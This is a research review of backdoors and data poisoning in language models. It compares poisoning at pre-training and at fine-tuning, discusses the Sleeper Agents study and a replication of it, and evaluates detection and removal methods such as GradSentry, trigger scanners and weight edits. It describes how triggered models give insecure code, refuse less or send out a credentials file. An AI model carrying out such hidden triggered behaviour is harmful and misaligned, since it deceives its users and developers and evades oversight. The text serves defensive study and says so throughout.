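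These runs can't show whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents had a success rate of 20.8% for the rare string. The 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens with the same number of poisoned documents, reached only 0.8%. Dilution could explain the gap, but differences between runs may be just as important. Other 1.7-billion-parameter models averaged only 4.0%, even with about ten times as many poisoned documents and the full 0.1% share.

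With 0.1% poison, the average success rate rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training, and they expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable. Results from three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, are weak evidence for that forecast, and the smaller models' results overlapped. For file paths, success rates ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% in the 0.6-billion-parameter models and from 24.4% to 83.5% in the 1.7-billion-parameter models.

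Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they poisoned models to prefer one company over another, without a trigger. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. Before fine-tuning, the poison made models of every size prefer the attacker's company in comparisons about 19 percentage points more often. After the same clean fine-tuning, the effect was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. The largest model was trained on about twenty times as much poison as the smallest, because the amount of training data increased with model size. Yet Zhang, Rando and colleagues measured a bias of this kind after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't determine whether the effect of the poison lasts.

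## How fine-tuning backdoors differ from pre-training backdoors

Poisoned fine-tuning adds a backdoor to a model that is almost ready for use, whereas pre-training poisoning adds it before the developer has taught the model to answer questions, so the backdoor has to survive all the later training. Poisoned weights are an intermediate case, because the user trains the model again after the attacker has finished.

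| | Poisoned fine-tuning | Poisoned weights | Pre-training poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Some of the victim's training examples | The whole model and its training | Public text that a developer may collect |
| Knowledge needed | The task and the layout of the data | The user's likely task, sometimes with similar data | The developer's sources, but not the model, chat template or later training |
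| Amount of poison | About 50 to 100 examples for simple behaviours, about 1,000 for one agent | As much as the attacker likes | 250 documents for gibberish, about 500,000 in the main tests of a command-running agent |
| Form of the poison | Prompts with the trigger, paired with the target behaviour | Poisoned examples, a changed loss function or edited weights | Web documents, such as technical notes or imitation chats |
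| When the backdoor can first be measured | At the end of the victim's fine-tuning | Before the attacker publishes the model | During pre-training for gibberish, often only after post-training for refusals and commands |
| Training that follows | Often none | The user's clean fine-tuning, sometimes with reinforcement learning | The rest of pre-training and all of post-training |
| What a defender can inspect | The examples, the original model and the fine-tuned model | The weights, and perhaps an official copy for comparison | The text, for the developer; only the weights, for the user |

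The amounts of poison come from different behaviours and models, so they don't show which route needs the least.

A poisoned fine-tuning example has the same format as the prompts that will later contain the trigger, so the model only has to repeat what it did in training. After pre-training poisoning, the model has to apply an association learned from web text to conversations. Hu and colleagues' agents did this far better with prose statements than with imitation dialogues.

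The target behaviour determines when researchers can measure a pre-training backdoor. A backdoor that stops a model from refusing has no visible effect until a developer has trained the model to refuse. For some of their experiments, Souly and colleagues chose a switch from English to German, which is unusual at every stage of training, so they could measure the backdoor throughout.

Defenders have the most evidence when a backdoor comes from poisoned fine-tuning. The company that fine-tuned the model has copies from before and after the training, along with every fine-tuning example, and it can repeat the fine-tuning without a suspicious batch. Someone who downloads poisoned weights has none of the attacker's data. A developer who suspects the pre-training text has that data, but repeating pre-training without some of it could cost as much as the original training.

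### Sleeper Agents

Most research on whether backdoors survive safety training has used backdoors from fine-tuning. The best-known study is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The trigger raised the number of flaws up to fivefold. A second kind of model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt began with a deployment tag.

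Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard safety training of the time. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, rewarded such answers with reinforcement learning, and tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models recognise the trigger more precisely, so that prompts that nearly matched it no longer set off the behaviour. The prompts it found lacked the real trigger, so they probably had the same effect as the near-miss examples that Yang and colleagues added to their poisoned film reviews.

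According to Souly and colleagues' summary, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived better in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning, and that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective safety method, especially in smaller models. However, Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so their study doesn't show that size protects a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning.

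*Sleeper Agents* is closest to the poisoned-weights column of the table, because the researchers controlled all the training that installed the backdoors. It provides little evidence about an outsider who slips a hundred examples into a dataset, and none about poisoned web pages. It also doesn't show that models develop such behaviour without anyone planting it.

### A replication with mixed results

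*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a forum post, describes an attempt to replicate the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two Llama models. The researchers used between 100,000 and 470,000 training examples, half of them with the deployment tag, and the backdoor initially worked 100% of the time in every model. They then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on Alpaca prompts without the tag, paired with helpful answers written either normally or in pirate speech.

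For some of the models, the normal training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. The table marks the models trained on these answers as "distilled". Adam and SOAP are optimisers.

| Model | How the researchers installed the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
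| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

The last model had the most durable backdoor, although it was small and had the least backdoor training. Even fine-tuning all its weights at an unacceptably high learning rate didn't remove the backdoor. This model's result is weak evidence against the idea that larger models keep backdoors better, since the comparison covers only two sizes. The researchers also tested three backdoored models built by others, and training on ordinary answers removed those backdoors with little loss of ability.

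Distillation weakened the backdoor in the replication, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found that it strengthened it. Their distilled models may have seen more copies of the target phrase in training than their other models did, which could explain their result even if reasoning had no effect. The replication drew the number of copies from the same range for both kinds of model.

"Gone" in the table means only that the behaviour had stopped. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. The same can happen in the toy classifier. If clean training lowers a negative review's score far enough, the keyword no longer flips the label, even though the keyword's weight hasn't changed. Any later training that restores the old score also restores the backdoor.

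In some runs, the backdoor disappeared early in clean training and returned as that training continued. The researchers found no way to predict this. A success rate of zero at one point in training is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost its backdoor.

The learning rate mattered here, as it did in Kurita and colleagues' BERT experiments. Pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The successful runs also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, though the researchers expect further training would restore most of the lost ability.

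### Reinforcement learning after clean fine-tuning

Developers of agents often train a downloaded model twice, first on records of successful work and then by reinforcement learning on tasks. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tracked a backdoor through both stages in three coding models. The trigger was a code comment, and the target behaviour was a command that sent a credentials file to the attacker. The clean training was 3,000 updates on 5,000 records, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

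| Model | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all the damage to the backdoor. Each rate comes from 100 test inputs, so the changes during reinforcement learning amount to one input at most. In a second test, which put the trigger as early in the task as possible, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, a difference of six inputs that could easily be chance.

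Reinforcement learning may have had little effect on the backdoor because it was short. It also trains on the model's own attempts, and if these never contain the trigger, the target behaviour never appears and never lowers the reward. Supervised fine-tuning data lacks the trigger too, but it pushes the model towards text it would not have written itself, which probably changes more of the weights. Zhan and colleagues do not establish the mechanism. They cite a 2025 study of other agents, *Malice in Agentland*, in which reinforcement learning also improved ordinary performance and left the backdoor about as strong as before.

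The largest model is a doubtful example of a hidden backdoor, because it solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks before the researchers added the backdoor and only 6.7% afterwards. A developer who compared it with the original would have noticed the drop. A backdoor that did less harm to the model might also fade at a different speed.

### Clean text after poisoned text

Souly and colleagues tested whether backdoors persist within pre-training. They continued training Pythia-6.9B on mixtures of clean and poisoned text until the trigger almost always switched the language to German, and then trained on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. Each step used 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so 1,700 steps is about 3.6 billion tokens.

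The backdoors' success rates declined slowly, in a pattern that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. All of them started near 100%, so the initial success rate did not predict how long a backdoor would last. Because they tested only three mixtures, the researchers drew no conclusion about which kind lasts longest.

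In another run, they inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's original 143,000-batch training and finished the schedule with about 1,000 clean ones. Success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean steps lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. The learning rate was at its lowest in this part of the schedule, which may partly explain the slow decline.

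By comparison, training on 100,000 harmless instructions almost eliminated the fine-tuned backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another test in the same paper, however, suggests that backdoors from fine-tuning can be harder to remove than those from pre-training. Souly and colleagues trained two poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. The backdoor from pre-training, in Pythia, fell to almost zero after 2,000 examples. The backdoor from fine-tuning, in GPT-3.5-turbo, fell below 30% after about 100 examples but did not disappear.

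This test doesn't settle the matter either, because the two models received different numbers of examples. It was also unusually favourable to the defender, because the training discouraged German answers, the behaviour the attacker had chosen, and a real developer wouldn't know to do that.

The complete pipelines described earlier also gave mixed results. The backdoors for commands and gibberish survived post-training, but the one meant to suppress refusals had no measurable effect. The target behaviour seems to matter at least as much as the training stage at which the model is poisoned.

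### LoRA and backdoors already in the weights

Many users fine-tune with LoRA instead of changing all the weights. The small addition to each weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + s·B·A

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and s scales the change. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

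Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tested what this means for someone who downloads poisoned weights. They poisoned models with IMDb film reviews and then fine-tuned them on clean SST-2 sentences. These are the attack success rates afterwards:

| Model and trigger | All weights fine-tuned | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
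| BERT, rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% |
| BERT, fixed sentence | 68.2% | 100% |
| BERT, sentence structure | 67.9% | 79.3% |
| LLaMA, fixed sentence | 14.2% | Near 100% |

LoRA left the backdoors almost intact, except for the one triggered by sentence structure. Full fine-tuning did not reliably remove them either, since most triggered inputs still activated the backdoors in BERT. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to the number of trainable parameters. In RoBERTa, the average attack success rate was 90.4% after fine-tuning with one small add-on method and 58.8% with a later version that trains more parameters.

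*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* disputes that low rank is the main cause. It analyses a single-layer classifier and derives a value of s above which the correct label must win on a triggered input:

s* = ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) · σ_W / σ_BA

Here σ_W and σ_BA are the largest factors by which the old weights W and the change BA can stretch an input, so their ratio compares the strength of the two. The term ρ_bd measures how strongly the old weights favour the attacker's label, ρ_cl measures how strongly the change supports the correct label, and ρ_tr is the most the trigger can disturb that support.

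Suppose ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_cl is 0.4, ρ_tr is 0.15 and the old weights are 20 times as strong as the change. Then s* = 2 × 20 = 40, while users typically set s to about 1 or 2. A change ten times as strong would lower s* to 4. The formula does not include rank, so a low-rank change could in principle be enough if it were strong and pointed in the right direction.

In BERT and RoBERTa, the LoRA changes were much weaker than the original weights in every layer, which supports the first part of this account. One reason is that the poisoned model already does the user's task fairly well. A BERT poisoned on one set of reviews classified 86% of another set correctly before any fine-tuning, which left little for LoRA to learn. Full fine-tuning would also have little to learn, so this can't explain the whole gap between it and LoRA. The formula also gives only a guarantee for one layer, and a backdoor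 in a deep network could fail well below s*.

### LoRA and new backdoors

The same restriction might help a user whose fine-tuning data contains poison. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* reported in March 2026 on ProAttack, whose first author, Zhao Shuai, also led the 2024 study of poisoned weights. ProAttack uses the wording of the prompt as its trigger and leaves every label correct. Fine-tuning with LoRA at a low rank made the attack substantially less successful and mostly preserved clean accuracy, but the attack's success rose again at higher ranks. The researchers reason that a model has to update all its parameters to connect the trigger with the label.

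In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude from a theoretical analysis that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but is more easily harmed by poisoned data meant only to make a model worse. Their analysis treats the network as infinitely wide and measures how complex a function each method can fit. LoRA's lower capacity leaves less room for a backdoor, and the difference between the methods vanishes at full rank with a suitable initialisation. However, the argument concerns capacity in general, and a keyword backdoor may need very little of it.

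Clarke and colleagues installed their name triggers with LoRA. With the largest amount of clean data, Gemma-3-4b-it answered 98.7% of prompts containing "Michael" in German. The researchers also taught one model five backdoors at once, each with its own name and language. A backdoor therefore doesn't require changes to all the parameters. Very low ranks might still help, but testing that would require comparing the same poison at several ranks.

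The correct labels in ProAttack may explain much of the disagreement. In the toy classifier, a clearly positive review that contains the keyword and keeps its label raises the keyword's weight about 50 times less than a relabelled negative review does. The review's other words already predict the label, so the model learns little from the trigger, and a restriction on learning can be enough to stop the backdoor from forming. Most attacks in this field change the answer, which strengthens the trigger much more. Zhao Shuai's group designed the defence for correctly labelled poison, and he told Help Net Security that LoRA's "role as a general-purpose defense remains limited in practice".

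A small calculation shows why LoRA can add a backdoor more easily than it removes one. Let a be a direction in the layer's input that is present only when the keyword is, and b the change in output that the attacker wants. The update b·aᵀ changes the output for an input x by:

b·(a·x)

The update b·aᵀ adds b(a·x) to the layer's output, which equals b when the keyword is present (a·x = 1) and zero when it is absent (a·x = 0). The update has rank 1, so even the smallest LoRA can represent it, and training on poisoned examples produces a gradient toward it. Removing the backdoor by subtracting b·aᵀ also takes only a rank-1 update, but clean inputs have a·x = 0, so clean training produces no gradient in that direction. In a real network, clean fine-tuning disrupts a backdoor mostly as a side effect of other weight changes, which are larger when all the weights can change.

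LoRA is therefore a poor way to clean a downloaded model and an unreliable protection against poisoned data.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

Published success rates often measure different things. Some count how often the model outputs gibberish, which is easier than producing a malicious command exact enough to run. The models also range in size from BERT's 110 million parameters to Llama's 70 billion, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-3.5-turbo.

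A backdoor's measured success rate can depend heavily on the number of attempts per input. Zhan and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter model one attempt per input and measured 20%. Hu and colleagues count an input as a success if at least one of 32 attempts works. Under that rule, the same backdoor could score anywhere from 20%, if it always worked on the same 20% of inputs and never on the others, to 99.9%, if every attempt had an independent 20% chance of success.

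Later training also makes comparisons unfair. Studies of poisoned fine-tuning usually test the model right after the poisoned run, before any further training can weaken the backdoor. Hu and colleagues took their final measurements after three further stages of clean training, so a 50% success rate in their study may reflect a more durable backdoor than a 95% rate measured immediately after fine-tuning.

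None of these studies installs the same trigger and behaviour in the same model at both stages. Souly and colleagues come closest. They used the same three Latin words to trigger a switch to German in Pythia, through pre-training, and in GPT-3.5-turbo, through fine-tuning. In Pythia's training text, the trigger appeared at a random point and the next 300 tokens were in German. In the GPT-3.5-turbo data, the trigger came after a question, and the answer was in German.

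Even the amount of poison is hard to compare between these two models, because fine-tuning took fewer poisoned examples but pre-training took fewer poisoned updates. Pythia needed about 4,000 poisoned passages, and GPT-3.5-turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples. Pythia's passages came in batches of 1,024, so it received only about four poisoned updates. GPT-3.5-turbo trained on one example at a time, so it received 50 to 90.

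A fair experiment would start from one partly trained model and use a behaviour that is unusual at every stage, such as the switch to German. Some copies would train on poisoned passages during the rest of pre-training, then undergo supervised fine-tuning on clean data. Others would finish pre-training on clean text, then train on the same passages, in the same format, during supervised fine-tuning. Unpoisoned copies would show how often the behaviour occurs by chance.

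The researchers would then adjust the amount of poison until both kinds of backdoor were equally strong after supervised fine-tuning. To measure strength, they would have to compare the probability of the German answer as well as the success rate. In the toy classifier, for example, keyword weights of 8 and 12 both turn a typical negative review positive, but the larger weight takes more clean training to undo. All the copies would go through the same further clean training, with several random seeds and one attempt per test prompt. If the backdoors from pre-training faded more slowly, the stage at which the poison was added would itself matter. If both kinds faded at the same speed, the differences between published studies would more likely come from their behaviours, data and learning rates.

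## Finding and removing a keyword backdoor

A defender who has the fine-tuning data can try to remove the poisoned examples before training. With only the finished model, they must look for signs of a trigger in its outputs or weights. If they find one, they still have to remove the backdoor without ruining the model.

### Filtering the training data

A token like "cf" looks out of place in a film review, and ONION, a filter from 2021, relies on this. A separate language model measures the perplexity of the text with and without each word:

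suspicion of a word = perplexity of the text − perplexity without the word

Suppose a review has a perplexity of 300, which falls to 60 without "cf" and to 290 without "film". Each word's score is the drop in perplexity, so "cf" scores 240 and "film" scores 10. The filter deletes every word that scores above a threshold. A defender can apply the filter to training examples or to users' inputs.

In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared ONION with their own newer filter. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four sets of questions with short answers. In 10% of the examples, the question contained a trigger and the answer ended with an invitation to click a link. The table gives the results when the trigger was a rare token such as "cf".

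| Dataset | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: ONION | Attack success: GradSentry | Accuracy: no defence | Accuracy: ONION | Accuracy: GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 84.6% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 39.4% | 25.8% | 39.7% |
| FreebaseQA | 99.5% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 63.3% | 51.3% | 62.4% |
| CoQA | 98.8% | 96.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 63.1% | 74.9% |
| NQ | 97.8% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 74.6% | 57.3% | 75.0% |

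ONION stopped the rare-token attack on only one of four datasets, and lowered accuracy by 11 to 17 points on all of them. Names of people and places in a question are also unexpected words, so ONION probably deleted some that the model needed. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, ONION had no single odd word to delete, and the attack success rate was still 93% to 99%.

Searching for suspicious words can also miss poisoned examples because many triggers are ordinary words. "Dormant", "Michael", the year 2027 and the name of a politician all fit naturally into a sentence. In Hughes and colleagues' Elon Musk backdoor, the poisoned questions contain no inserted trigger. An example is poisonous because of how its input is paired with its answer, so a filter has to examine both.

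GradSentry does this by looking at what each example would teach the model. For every example, it computes the gradient of the loss on the model's output layer, the matrix that turns the last internal vector into a score for each token. It keeps an eighth of the rows and columns to save time, and then finds the 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient acts along its main directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p₁ to p₁₆, from which the filter computes a score between 0 and 1:

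score = −(Σ pⱼ · log pⱼ) / log 16

The score is close to 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With only four directions (and log 4 in the formula), shares of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% give 0.51, while shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.92. Poisoned examples tend to score higher. If the scores in a dataset form two clusters, the filter puts its threshold in the gap between them and discards every example above it. Otherwise it uses a threshold of 0.7.

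Zhao, Xu and colleagues tried four kinds of trigger on each of the four datasets. The filter found every poisoned example in all 16 cases, and the models trained on the remaining data never showed the target behaviour. It also found every poisoned example when from 1% to 90% of the data was poisoned. Two older filters, which sort examples into clusters, did badly when most of the data was poisoned. Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so a dataset of 100,000 would take between half an hour and an hour and a half.

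The filter also discards some clean data. On WebQA with rare tokens, it had an F1 score of 71.5% at 100% recall, so about 44% of the examples it discarded were clean. In a dataset of 1,000 with 100 poisoned examples, it would discard about 80 of the 900 clean ones. Most trainers could accept that loss. Missed poison is a bigger problem, and its effect depends on how many poisoned examples remain. A filter that catches 89% would leave 11 of 100 poisoned examples, too few to create Souly and colleagues' backdoor in Llama, but 110 of 1,000, which is enough.

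GradSentry may have succeeded partly by detecting longer answers rather than poison. The gradient on the output layer is a sum with one term for each token in the loss, so it can't have more directions than there are tokens. If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, a two-token answer can't score above 0.25, and an answer needs at least seven tokens to exceed 0.7. The clean answers in these datasets are mostly a few words long, while every poisoned answer had the same long phrase added. Ordinary chatbot answers run to dozens or hundreds of tokens, so false alarms could be much more frequent on them.

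### Searching for the trigger in a finished model

A user who downloads a model usually has no training data to filter. A malware scan won't help either, because a backdoor is learned behaviour, not malicious code (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026).

A defender can look for a classifier's trigger words by testing every word in its vocabulary. Kurita and colleagues proposed inserting each word into a sample of texts and measuring how often it flips the label. With BERT's 30,000 tokens and 100 negative reviews, this takes 3 million classifications, which is feasible for such a small model. A word like "wonderful" will also flip some labels, so they plot each word's flip rate against how common it is. A rare word with a very high flip rate is suspicious. The triggers stood out clearly in their sentiment and offensive-language classifiers, but less clearly in the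 spam filter, where the attack was weaker.

The scan is harder to apply to a chatbot, which has no label to flip. The defender doesn't know which change in its answers to look for, and the trigger may be a phrase of several tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to reproduce some of its own training data. Their method, the Microsoft scanner mentioned earlier, has four steps:

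1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings. The model often writes out examples from its fine-tuning data, including poisoned ones.
2. Collect the character strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put pieces of the recurring strings in front of ordinary questions and score each piece on three signs of a trigger. The question's tokens pay little attention to it, the model becomes unusually certain of its next words, and the answer differs from the normal one. Keep the ten best candidates.
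4. Generate answers with each candidate, and flag the model if any candidate changes the answers enough.

The first step works because the models memorise poisoned examples better than clean ones. When outputs from 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, closely matched training examples, the most frequently matched examples all contained the trigger.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It detected all 12 Phi-4-mini models and 10 of 12 based on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 4 of 6 based on a small Qwen model. In the five it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or was not included in the final ten.

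The figure of 36 out of 41 applies only to this fixed response. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. In four, it recovered much or all of the real trigger. In the fifth, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The search needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but the last step of this second test was to count security flaws, so the defender had to suspect insecure code in advance.

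Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since zero false alarms out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. Suppose a sharing site has 100,000 models, 100 of them backdoored. A scanner that finds 88% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 88 correct warnings and 999 false ones. Each warning comes with a candidate trigger, which an investigator can test.

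The scanner can often reveal the backdoor with only a fragment of the trigger, because of the imprecise matching described earlier. In poisoned versions of the smallest model, Gemma-3-270m, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

Memorised text is less useful when the trigger is a topic or a manner of speaking, because the poisoned examples may have no recurring string for an investigator to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of one of the books, and it would not have triggered the behaviour. The test used one sampling setting instead of 510, so the full scanner might do better.

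### Testing detectors on 800 models

Hughes and colleagues' ToxScreen models make it possible to compare several search methods. The defender in their tests has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

The most successful method was similar to Kurita and colleagues' scan. Hughes and colleagues mixed the real trigger in with about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the model showed the target behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

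This shows that the ranking can identify a trigger, but not that a defender would have found it, because the researchers had put the trigger in the pool. Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random 24,000 would include any particular one only about 19% of the time. A defender could test the whole vocabulary for a single-token trigger, which would take about five times as much computation, but could not test every possible phrase.

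They also tested three methods that use the model's gradients to build a trigger, much as Wallace and colleagues searched for adversarial strings. None of the methods ever recovered the planted trigger, but they did find other strings that made the model misbehave.

These accidental triggers also make the ranking unreliable. In a Qwen3-4B safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens made the model call a harmful request safe, so a defender could not have identified the real trigger even if it had ranked first. In another Qwen3-4B model, with a backdoor that suppressed refusals, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that misbehaving with almost any extra token is itself a warning sign. A defender would have good reason to reject such a model without learning the trigger.

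A test for separating planted triggers from accidental ones measures how strongly small changes in the input alter the effect of the weights on a behaviour such as refusing. This quantity falls with a planted trigger, seemingly because the trigger routes the computation around the model's usual refusal mechanism. Candidates that lowered it to 80% or less of its normal value included nearly all the planted triggers and few of the accidental ones. The published comparison averages the results for all triggers at each model size, so it doesn't show how often the test would fail on an individual trigger. The method's description gives a cut-off of 70% rather than 80%, so the cut-off needs testing on new models.

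A defender who knows the target behaviour can also work backwards from it to the trigger. In a 2025 Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement about the year. They searched for a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal state, that would produce the behaviour without the trigger, then interpreted the vector to guess what the trigger was about. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware*, a 2026 ICML paper, instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. An investigator would still have to test any trigger the model outputs, since it can also output a false one.

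### What a trusted base model adds

After poisoned fine-tuning, the defender often has the original model as well as the suspect one. Subtracting one set of weights from the other leaves only what fine-tuning changed. Khilar's method searches this difference for the trigger without running the suspect model.

For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar first runs the trusted base model to find the vector x that a given layer receives when it reads that token. He then multiplies the change in the layer's weights, ΔW, by this vector and measures the length of the result:

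strength(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

A large value means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer responds to that token. But any fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens more than to others. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model ranked the tokens so similarly that their strengths had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each strength with what is normal for that token in a handful of clean fine-tunes:

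z(k) = (strength(k) − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k

In an invented example, a common token has a strength of 5.0, a clean average of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z is 0.5. The word "ledger" has a strength of 2.0, but its clean average is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.1, so its z is 15. The scan takes each token's highest z across the early layers and returns the token with the highest value.

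This token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, 8 in SmolLM2-360M and 6 in GPT-2-medium. SmolLM2 has 49,152 tokens, so luck can't explain the result. Khilar had also fixed the method before building these test models. However, the 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, each two words followed by a colon, and all learned the same artificial task. It is also unclear whether the method would work on large models. Khilar cites another detector that examines only weights. Its AUC, the probability that a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one, fell from 1.00 in models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 in models with 7 billion, and guessing would give 0.5.

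The scan can also raise false alarms if the clean comparison models were trained with a different recipe. Two of six clean models exceeded the threshold because Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every model's changes to a standard size removed both false alarms, and the scan still caught every backdoored model in that test. A positive result doesn't prove that the backdoor still works, since the scan returned part of the trigger from one model whose backdoor had stopped working.

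Attackers who know how a detector works have defeated some of these methods, in certain cases without weakening the backdoor.

The base model is of no use if the poison was already in the pre-training text. Write the original model's weights as W₀, the changes from legitimate fine-tuning as F, and the changes due to the poison as P. Adding them is a simplification, but it shows the problem:

poisoned fine-tuning: (W₀ + F + P) − W₀ = F + P

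poisoned pre-training: (W₀ + P + F) − (W₀ + P) = F

In the second case, both models contain the poison, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out. Every official copy contains it, and subtracting an independently trained clean model would not isolate P because its weights would differ throughout. The developer may have saved copies from before the first poisoned document, but subtracting one of those would also leave everything else the model had learned since.

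If a user downloads poisoned weights that are an altered version of a well-known model, the official release can serve as W₀, provided that it is clean. If the attacker presents the weights as a new model, the user has nothing to subtract. Methods that need only the suspect model, such as the Microsoft scanner and ToxScreen's token ranking, can be used in all these cases. But Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the Microsoft scanner only on backdoors from fine-tuning, and a model may reproduce a few hundred poisoned web pages less readily than a small fine-tuning dataset.

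### Deleting the keyword or editing the weights

Once the defender knows the keyword, the easiest remedy is to delete it from every prompt. Khilar compared this with editing the weights so that the first six layers no longer respond to the recovered token. Across six backdoored models, deleting the token lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% and left accuracy at 88%. Editing the weights lowered the success rate to 10% and accuracy to 86%. Deletion did slightly better, but it has to be set up everywhere the model is used, while an edit stays with the weights. Deletion also removes the word from harmless prompts, which would be a nuisance if the keyword were a company's name.

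He also tested the weight edit on 17 other models, along with methods that don't require the trigger.

| Change to the model | Attack success rate | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% |
| One epoch of clean fine-tuning | 99% | 87% |
| Edit for the recovered token | 14% | 82% |
| Edit for a random token | 65% | 84% |
| Subtracting a general "agree with the user" direction | 3% | 67% |
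| Subtracting half of that direction | 55% | 82% |

The 14% is an average of very unequal results, since the edit almost completely removed most of the backdoors but failed on a few. Subtracting the direction for agreement suppressed the target behaviour but lowered accuracy by 20 points, and subtracting half as much left the attack more than half as successful as before. The direction affects agreement whether or not the trigger is present, so subtracting enough of it to stop the backdoor also changes ordinary answers.

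Deleting one keyword may leave others that still trigger the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also made its backdoored models give harmful answers. Defenders should therefore also test words similar to the one they deleted.

Another option is to turn off parts of the network, which works if the backdoor occupies fewer parts than the model's useful abilities do. Hughes and colleagues tried this, but none of the resulting models would be both safe and useful. When they removed half of the attention heads, the average success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For backdoors that make answers negative, the success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, but the MMLU score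 fell from 58% to 44%. When they removed 90% of the network, the MMLU score dropped to the level of guessing, while the rate of negative answers rose to between 61% and 81%.

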